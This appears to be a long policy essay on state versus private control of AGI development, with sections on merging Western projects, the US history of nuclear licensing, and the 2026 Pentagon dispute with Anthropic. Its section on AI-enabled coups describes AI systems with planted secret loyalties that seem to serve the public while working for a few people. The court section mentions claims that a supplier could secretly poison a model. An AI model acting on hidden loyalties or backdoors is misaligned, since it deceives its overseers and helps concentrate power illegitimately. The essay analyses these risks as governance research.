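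The act may offer another way to the same result. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the president can compel companies to accept some contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took all the advanced chips for its own project, it would in effect ban frontier training anywhere else without owning any developer. Lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially if Congress or the courts objected.

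In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose nationalizing the two companies if investors give up on them. Congress would turn their research arms into something like national laboratories and their data centres into regulated utilities. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the companies can make lasting profits, because new models are expensive, go out of date within months and closely resemble one another. Free models, many of them Chinese, are also only a few months behind.

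That condition is far from met. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but the sale did not calm nervous markets. Schneier and Sanders also want nearly the opposite of the commission's plan. Their public laboratories would limit spending on training and give up the pursuit of AGI, which they call "fanciful" and "anti-social". They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. None of these has produced a model that competes with the best American ones.

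### One Western project or several

The most careful analysis of a merger is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They call it rough and offer their conclusions as best guesses. They examine four things that would change if all Western work on AGI moved into a single project.

**Racing within the West.** A single Western project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete, and a government could also reduce racing by regulating separate companies. Competition also does some good, for example when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much.

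Hadshar and Davidson compare the merger with a well-regulated industry, which the United States still lacked two years later. They had named weak regulation as one way they could be wrong, and so far the evidence on this point favours a merger rather more than they expected.

**Racing with China.** Pooling the chips of several companies could speed up American work and so lengthen the country's lead. Oddly, this might reduce racing, because a country with a long lead can afford to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. But there are several ways this could fail:

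- China might merge its own developers in response, and perhaps do it more efficiently.
- A large official project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies.
- China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.
- Politicians who had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

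The commission's wording, "dedicated to racing", shows that the last problem is real. Hadshar and Davidson think the overall effect on the race with China is unclear, but their best guess is that the race would intensify.

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is 45% when four American companies and one Chinese project compete with enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability of *µ* = 2 and everyone's capability visible. If the four companies merge and enmity does not change, the chance falls to 23%. But if the merger leads the two countries to regard each other's success as equal to a disaster (*e* = 1), the chance is 42%, almost as high as without the merger.

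A longer lead does not necessarily help either, because in the model, the safety level a leader can maintain is its lead divided by enmity. If a merger raises a country's lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, that level falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

**Information security.** A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on each and closer access to government expertise. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand China's full effort on its own, and that security would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) states that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer in the United States.

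On the other hand, a single national project would be a much more attractive target, and spies might start trying to infiltrate it earlier, before its defences were ready. It could also grow so large that its employees and buildings gave spies more ways in than several smaller companies would. A government that wanted better security could instead provide it to several companies or require it of them.

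In an invented example, five companies each have an independent 0.1 chance of losing their weights to thieves, so the chance that at least one does is about 0.41. A merged project is safer as long as the extra attention it draws from attackers does not push its own chance above 0.41, about four times the chance for a single company. This is quite a strong argument for merging to protect against ordinary criminals, because they would not become much more capable. It is weaker against China, which has the skill to attack any target and would have the most reason to attack this one. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to do more to protect weights from lesser thieves than from China.

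A closed project would also keep its models away from malicious members of the public, but this helps only with capabilities that aren't already available elsewhere. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, points out that a state can restrict access to uranium, whereas AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread across borders, partly through free Chinese models. If those models really are only months behind, a state project can keep a given capability from criminals for only a few months.

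**Power.** Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any single company, and no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses. It would feel no commercial pressure to sell its best AI widely and cheaply, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison. It would also be closer to the government, because a president could easily monitor one project closely but not five companies.

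Careful design could limit the damage. The project might only train and test models, then let many companies adapt them and sell access. Congress could forbid the project from investing in the media or lobbying politicians. But these limits would depend on policy, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson write that they have seen no convincing account of what would stop a single project from ignoring its limits once it had become hugely powerful.

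They conclude that the effects of a merger are "very unclear", but that it is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power. That conclusion depends a good deal on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many others do. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher, and that a merger would give safety work more time, could accept the rest of their reasoning and still want a single project. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

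Aschenbrenner would say that there is no real choice, because some form of government project is inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson disagree. They argue that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but that there is room for at least two if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. The government will certainly want to be involved for national security reasons, they argue, but it can use contracts and partnerships. American officials are far more involved than they were two years ago, but the developers are still separate companies, which fits Hadshar and Davidson's view somewhat better.

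### The number of projects and who controls them

The debate often treats "one project" and "state control" as the same thing, but either can exist without the other.

| | Private control | State control |
|---|---|---|
| One project | A company that has left its rivals far behind or bought them | Aschenbrenner's Project |
| Several projects | The American industry in 2026 | Public laboratories that compete with one another |

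Schneier and Sanders' plan would create a mixture in the bottom row, since it would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies but leave Google and Meta private. A state can also divide its experts between rival institutions, as the United States has done with its nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952.

A single project ends domestic competition, leaves customers without an alternative and removes the outside experts who could recognise an abuse. A private monopoly would have the same effects. State control gives the people who run the AI an army, a police force and the power to classify information. It also removes the authority that could step in if a company became too powerful, and it may look more threatening to foreign governments. But it also frees the project from investors who want a quick return and makes elected politicians responsible for what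 the project does.

Much of Hadshar and Davidson's case against a merger is thus about monopoly, and would be weaker against a state that ran two or three competing laboratories. The same distinction weakens the security argument for a takeover, because protecting the weights better may well require the state's help but doesn't require the state to own or merge the companies.

### How AI could help someone seize power

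Even dictators have always needed other people, such as soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this dependence. They think a small group could take power, even in an established democracy, by using AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack.

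One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and their developers train them to obey whoever is in charge, nobody is left to refuse an unlawful order. State control makes this worse because a government already commands the army and the police, and in its own project it would also decide whom the AI obeys, without negotiating with a supplier. A company's chief executive could have an equally obedient AI workforce, but would still need to obtain weapons or take over the state's.

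AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the law and the public while working for a small group. A few compromised systems could give rise to a whole disloyal workforce. Davidson and colleagues think that officials or foreign agents might plant such loyalties, but that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced their employees with loyal AI. Private control increases this danger when an army buys systems it cannot inspect from a company whose executives oversaw the training. State control gives the project's director the same opportunity. If there is only one project and it is secret, fewer independent experts could discover what the director has done.

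The remaining danger is that senior people in a project or a government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. Competing companies have a reason to sell their best models, so under private control this danger arises mainly if one company gets far ahead of the others, as in Cotra's scenario. A single state project would have exclusive access from the start, and it could cite national security as a respectable reason for keeping that access.

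State control therefore looks worse on open loyalty and exclusive access, while private control looks worse on secret loyalty, at least while buyers can't inspect what they buy. Davidson and colleagues expect the likeliest plotters to be leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A state project would put all of them in the same chain of command, making it easier for them to conspire and harder for any of them to restrain the others. The remedies Davidson and colleagues propose include sharing frontier systems with several parties and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A single state project would make sharing much harder and buying from independent suppliers impossible.

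Aschenbrenner answers that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to. He writes that centuries-old institutions prevent this, including courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, whereas AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". His point about companies is fair, but a general's refusal matters largely because subordinates might refuse too. If AI systems did the subordinates' work, the old institutions would restrain a president only if someone had trained the AI to refuse illegal orders.

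The nuclear chain of command is also a poor model of shared decision-making. Gibbons notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. She compares the president to the heads of frontier AI companies, who can each release a system that might eventually harm millions. Moving AI into the nuclear chain of command would replace one powerful individual with another, though the new one would be elected.

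### If the first AGI project ruled the world

The best argument for government leadership starts from an extreme case. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would follow if the first AGI project became so powerful that it was in effect the world's government. Whoever builds the first AGI decides whose instructions it follows. If AI then improves itself fast enough, the project could gain an advantage that no other organisation or country could resist, and its internal rules would in practice become the world's constitution.

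Corporate rules would be a bad constitution because nobody has designed or tested them for governing political power. An AGI loyal to a chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat. If it were loyal to the company's formal structure, the chief executive might outwit the board, conspire with it or stop obeying it. Even if none of this happened, the largest shareholders would rule everyone else. Democratic government has a much better record and more legitimacy. Forethought also expects governments to take over a private project eventually, and thinks a project they plan in advance would be better than one they seize in a hurry.

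This argument is modest, as Forethought acknowledges. It shows only that the possibility of world rule makes government leadership more attractive than it would otherwise be. In the same note, Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to gain such power, because its government can step in first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 2% chance of becoming that powerful and an 80% chance of then turning into an autocracy. The overall risk is 1.6%. A state project with a 10% chance of becoming that powerful and only a 30% chance of then becoming an autocracy carries a risk of 3%. A state project with better rules can therefore still be riskier if state control makes absolute power more likely. Forethought prefers several democratic governments to one, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

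### The case for leaving AI to the market

Adam Thierer rejects the idea that anyone should be in charge of AI as a whole. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets are a way to find out what works, because companies try different ideas, customers choose among the results, and bad ideas fail. If the government owned the industry, officials would have to decide in advance which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer also sees a threat to free speech, which is a reasonable worry because a government that ran the country's main AI systems could influence their answers to political questions. He would address AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

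His argument is strongest against nationalizing the whole industry. Khanna separates frontier models from the chips and data centres that support them, and from the thousands of small companies that build products on them. The concerns about catastrophe and concentrated power apply mainly to frontier models, while a state would do the most harm by taking over the small companies, which depend on speed and experimentation. Khanna expects state ownership of frontier models alone to make AI safer but slower and less capable.

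Whether slowness is a drawback depends on why someone wants a state project. The commission wanted to reach AGI before China, so a slow project would defeat its purpose. People who mostly fear a reckless race might consider slower progress the main benefit of state ownership. Thierer's alternative also requires Congress to pass general rules. If it can't, the practical choice may be between state control and very little control, and his case then depends on how dangerous one thinks unregulated companies are.

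### Safeguards and secrecy

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a single state project, and instead describes how to make one less dangerous. The project's leaders should be ready to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence shows that they can't do it safely. Seven safeguards would support this:

- Technical staff report dangerous capabilities to the leadership and have protected ways to express dissent.
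- Both staff and leaders can call an emergency pause, and each new stage of development requires a positive case that it is safe.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can approve or refuse new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems.
- Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division follows foreign projects and prepares for events such as a theft of weights or an internal power grab.
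- Another team develops ways to verify international limits on AI, for example with controls built into chips.
- The board sets limits on how far AI systems may take over AI research.

Under some proposals, staff would report at fixed intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list, and whenever "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown by a set factor. In 2025, OpenAI's own policy called for new tests when effective compute had grown twofold, Anthropic's when it had grown fourfold, and Google DeepMind's when it had grown sixfold. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence messages. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff could object to decisions anonymously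 through a representative, and the project would have to resolve each complaint as well as record it.

These measures would probably work better against accidents than against a coup. Most warnings go to the project's leaders and executive branch officials, who are among the people Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to abuse the system. The board is the main exception, because Congress would give it the power to refuse. If its members were truly independent, it would create a joint veto inside the government. But it would have to use that veto against an administration that could claim any delay would help China, and outsiders would struggle to judge who was right if the evidence was secret.

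The wartime atomic bomb project is a discouraging precedent for democratic oversight of a secret government project. Most of Congress did not know about it, and neither did Vice President Harry Truman. As a senator, Truman had led an investigation into waste in war production, but he agreed to leave the project alone when the secretary of war asked him to. He learned the details only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945, less than four months before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The secrecy was partly meant to keep the project from the Soviet Union, but Soviet intelligence had spies in it and had known about it for years.

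An AGI project would be harder to hide. Aschenbrenner, who mentions Truman's ignorance in a footnote, thinks Congress would have to be involved because the project would cost trillions of dollars, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. This would avoid a repeat of 1945 only in that legislators would know the project existed. They could still approve its budget every year without learning what its AI could do and whom it obeyed, which they would also need to know.

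## Nuclear power in the United States: from state monopoly to licensed companies

From 1946 to 1954 the US federal government had a near-monopoly on nuclear energy. Since then, private companies have built and owned reactors under government licence. For the first twenty years of this public-private system, the agency that had run the monopoly also issued the licences.

### The monopoly of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to take over what the wartime Manhattan Project had built. The AEC owned all fissionable material in the United States, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and existing owners lost title to theirs in return for compensation. The AEC also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb. Companies could run such plants under contract, with frequent government inspections.

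The Act also provided for commercial licences, but these were of little use to a power company. No licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product, and an ordinary uranium reactor produces plutonium as it runs.

The Act made secrecy automatic. "Restricted data" covered all data on making or using nuclear weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power with it, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. A physicist's new reactor calculation was therefore secret as soon as it existed, even if no official had seen it. Disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The Act also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

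### Why Congress let companies in

The Cold War had justified the monopoly, but by 1954 it had become the main reason for ending it. The country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history of the agency that now licenses reactors, describes a fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to produce useful nuclear electricity. In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won the race. Officials also wanted a peaceful achievement to set against the hydrogen bomb.

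The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors and gave them access to much of the technical information they had been asking for. The government kept the weapons. It also owned the fuel and lent it to the companies until 1964, when Congress amended the law to cover material "whether owned by the Government or others", according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to load fuel and run it.

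Permission alone attracted few companies, because nuclear plants would cost much more than coal or oil plants and many engineering problems were still unsolved. In 1955 the AEC offered to do research for the companies in its laboratories, pay for some of their own research and waive the charge for fuel for seven years. The companies would pay for construction and most running costs. By that August, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build plants, two of them without government help.

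Private development was too slow for the Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for Congress. In 1956 two of them proposed that the AEC build six plants itself, and Congress narrowly rejected the bill. The AEC preferred private development and was now under heavy pressure to show that this approach worked.

### Who would pay for an accident

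Insurance was the other obstacle. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, more than they offered any other industry, but a severe accident could cost far more. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of federal money to the private $60 million and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Walker and Wellock write that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure "rather arbitrarily" because nobody could estimate the possible damage and he did not want to promise the industry unlimited federal money.

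Congress said the Act was meant to protect the public and to encourage the industry. An example with hypothetical accidents shows how far these aims are compatible. Suppose that without the Act, a reactor's owner has $60 million of insurance and another $200 million of assets that victims could claim.

| Damage | Victims receive without the Act | Victims receive with the Act | Federal payment |
|---|---|---|---|
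| $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | None |
| $500 million | $260 million | $500 million | $440 million |
| $2 billion | $260 million | $560 million | $500 million |

In the worst of these accidents, the Act gives victims an extra $300 million and saves the owner $200 million, both at taxpayers' expense. Victims still bear $1.44 billion of the damage unless Congress approves more compensation. If the owner had been able to pay the full $2 billion, the cap would have left victims much worse off. In both cases, the owner faces no further liability once damage passes the insured $60 million, so it has less financial reason to prevent the largest accidents.

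In 1975, Congress shifted the burden back towards the industry by making all owners of large reactors share the cost of any accident that exceeded one plant's insurance (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). By 1982 there were enough reactors for these payments to replace the federal money. Today each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident cost more than that, owners would owe up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

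The system has worked well for the accidents that have happened. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in the United States. But the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage, about fifteen times the $13.4 billion that the American system could provide in 2020. The public therefore still bears most of the risk of a catastrophic accident.

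### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act gave the AEC the jobs of making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. The last two soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a more complex and less familiar type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

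While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before running the reactor. One commissioner who voted in favor said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program".

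This was formally a joint veto, but it gave little protection because the regulator and the company both badly needed the project to succeed. The experts had no stake in its success, but they could only advise. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the experts' reports on licence applications and hold public hearings on every reactor.

Orders for reactors jumped from four in 1965 to 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The new reactors were also much larger than any in operation. Engineers worried that if a large one lost its cooling water, the fuel could melt through the containment building, so safety came to depend on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

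In late 1970 and early 1971, small-scale experiments suggested that emergency cooling systems might fail. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the reactor core. The test model differed considerably from a real reactor, so the result was only a warning, but it led the AEC to write new rules within months. The AEC also tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the Joint Committee, because the news could have delayed licences and weakened support for its breeder programme. It had already moved money from safety research on existing designs to breeder development.

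Critics objected that the AEC regulated the same industry it promoted. In 1974 Congress divided it into a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing and safety. Safety was only one reason for the split. President Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo, partly because he hoped it would approve plants faster. The Joint Committee's staff had considered a split as early as 1956 and advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work.

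Walker and Wellock, who wrote as the NRC's own historians, find that the AEC's promotional role damaged its credibility. They also credit the AEC with high design standards and with imposing requirements that the industry opposed, although they might be expected to judge the NRC's predecessor harshly. The split did not prevent serious accidents. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama nearly disabled a reactor's safety equipment two months after the NRC opened, and half the core melted at Three Mile Island four years later. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants before Three Mile Island, but neither the NRC nor anyone else had put the reports together.

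### What the change can explain

| | Monopoly, 1946–1954 | Licensed companies, from 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil development | No commercial reactors | Six sizeable reactors running by 1962, then a boom in orders |
| Safety oversight | AEC supervised its own reactors | AEC licensed companies, then the NRC did |
| Secrecy | Nearly all technical data | Much less for industry, though weapons data stayed secret |
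| Spread of weapons | Soviet test in 1949 | Gradual spread, with ten nuclear-armed states in all by 2024 |

The change of law allowed companies to build reactors, but it explains less about how quickly they did so, because the boom began more than ten years later. In 1963 General Electric offered a complete plant for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market, and its rival Westinghouse followed. Worries about air pollution from coal also contributed to the boom. Utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, although companies still owned and built them under licence.

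An article on OODA Loop, a technology and security site, calls the AEC "a cautionary tale against nationalization" because it put weapons ahead of electricity that might have become almost free. It is fair to say that the AEC put weapons first, but very doubtful that electricity would have become almost free, since companies found nuclear plants expensive even with free research and free use of fuel. The narrow defeat of the 1956 bill also suggests that a state monopoly could have built power stations if Congress had wanted them.

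Safety records from the two periods are hard to compare because only small government reactors operated under the monopoly. The AEC's conflict of interest predated private ownership, since under the monopoly it had owned the reactors, promoted the technology and judged its safety, largely in secret. Licensing gave outsiders more ways to object. Environmental groups took the AEC to court over a plant in Maryland and won in 1971, and Minnesota set radiation limits for one plant at about 3% of the federal level. The hybrid system helped create these opportunities, though growing distrust of government in the late 1960s also encouraged people to use them.

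The change reduced secrecy about reactor technology, but the U.S. Congress (1954) kept restricted data as a legal category, with criminal penalties for disclosing it. The AEC's secrecy about safety tests in 1971 was meant more to protect the industry than to protect weapons information. This supports the critics' prediction that a hybrid may use the state's habits of secrecy for commercial ends.

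Ownership of American power stations explains very little about the spread of nuclear weapons. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that some American policymakers expected to keep the bomb to themselves indefinitely, until the Soviet test of 1949 proved them wrong. The state monopoly was at its strictest at the time. Later, the Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries, probably sped up the spread of weapons, but it also produced much of the system of inspections and controls that slowed it. The United States could have shared reactors abroad while keeping those at home under state ownership.

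### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several writers want AI policy to copy parts of this history. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (de La Bruyère and Picarsic, The National Interest, 2025) recommends the 1954 Act as a model because it combined private development with a single federal regulator. The Act did bring in private companies, but for twenty years the regulator also promoted the industry. An AI version of the Act would need to keep regulation and promotion separate from the start. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) looks to the older tradition of contractor-run government laboratories, which have protected nuclear secrets since 1946 and have some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

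In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison between nuclear technology and AI. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, so a government can control who gets them. AI's closest equivalent is advanced chips, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse chips.

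Model weights are also harder to keep track of than nuclear fuel. When the AEC lent fuel to a company, it could weigh what came back and ask about anything missing. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, and anyone who has the copy can easily make more. The AEC's control of fuel therefore has no close counterpart for a finished model, though a government could still count the chips needed to train a new one.

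Nuclear power also had a different political starting point from AI. In 1946 the government already had the factories, the material and most of the experts, so Congress could create a state monopoly without taking an industry away from private owners. In 1954 Congress gave companies rights they had never had, and it could attach conditions because they needed the government's fuel, data and insurance. AI companies already own their models and train them without a government license, so a licensing law would take rights away from them, and the government has less to offer in return.

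The government could offer AI developers some protection from lawsuits. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers liable for catastrophes even when they are not at fault, up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. The cap should be well above what a developer could pay, so that victims lose little compensation because of it. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies any more careful. That figure may be too low for a developer worth far more, although a catastrophe would probably destroy much of the developer's value. Insurers would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over this.

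Trout's more promising lesson concerns how nuclear companies police each other through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the removal of the utility's top executives. Shared liability gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety, and a public regulator backs the inspectors. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning would have neither advantage under current law.

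*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that objections to the nuclear analogy apply mostly to weapons, and that civilian power plants are a close parallel to AI because the damage from a failure could exceed any ordinary means of compensation. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use the analogy and finds that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, for instance by showing which policies would fail. The AEC's double duty is a useful warning of this kind, because any agency that must both speed up and restrain a technology could face the same conflict.

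The two-step licence would be harder to apply to AI. A construction permit corresponds roughly to permission to train a model, and an operating licence to permission to release it. By 1970 the AEC took more than 18 months to decide on a construction permit, while AI developers release new models every few months. A finished reactor is also harmless until someone loads the fuel, so the regulator can safely inspect it and refuse the licence. A trained model can be dangerous before its release, because its developer can already use it and thieves can steal it.

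## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

The nuclear companies of the 1950s depended on the government and had to accept its conditions. In 2026, by contrast, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted a product that Anthropic owned, and Anthropic had its own conditions. Their dispute was over only one of the rights that make up control of a frontier model, the right to set terms of use.

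### Two refusals and two threats

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, most of which neither side disputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance, allowing it to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

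Anthropic's terms for this work let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even in offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly, the use of weapons that kill without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider rollout on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

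Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. A better model might resolve that concern while strengthening his objection to surveillance.

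Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

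Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, and told the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

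The formal letter, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." His message makes it hard to believe that he saw the company as a likely saboteur.

### What the designation does

The supply chain risk designation is a procurement power that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never applied it to an American company. Hegseth used section 3252 of the military code, which Congress wrote to protect defence computer systems from sabotage, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A memorandum of 5 March gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

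The legal effect was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that section 3252 still let defence contractors use Claude for other customers. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial activity.

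A designation can do much of its damage by making third parties cautious. Many companies reacted before the legal questions were settled. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Even after a court had struck down the wider ban, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

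### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and Washington, because different courts hear challenges under the two laws. Judge Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled them unlawful on 27 August.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it could not, and the government had no evidence to the contrary. Once the company delivers a model, it has no access to it, so it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

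Lin replied that many suppliers could do that. Anthropic stood out for its public criticism, and Michael's memorandum had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech, and the Fifth by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond.

Lin also found that section 3252 did not apply. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw nothing covert in a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required an intelligence official to assess the risk. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, made the assessment instead. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic and choose another supplier.

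The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government and refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

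On 25 September, the same three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk under the Act. That conclusion covered Claude's use by both the Pentagon and its contractors. The majority considered it Hegseth's job to balance the dangers of a new technology.

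The majority did not need to contradict Lin. Yang explains in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫* that the 2018 Act defines supply-chain risk more broadly than section 3252 and requires no bad motive, so even a well-meaning supplier can count as a risk.

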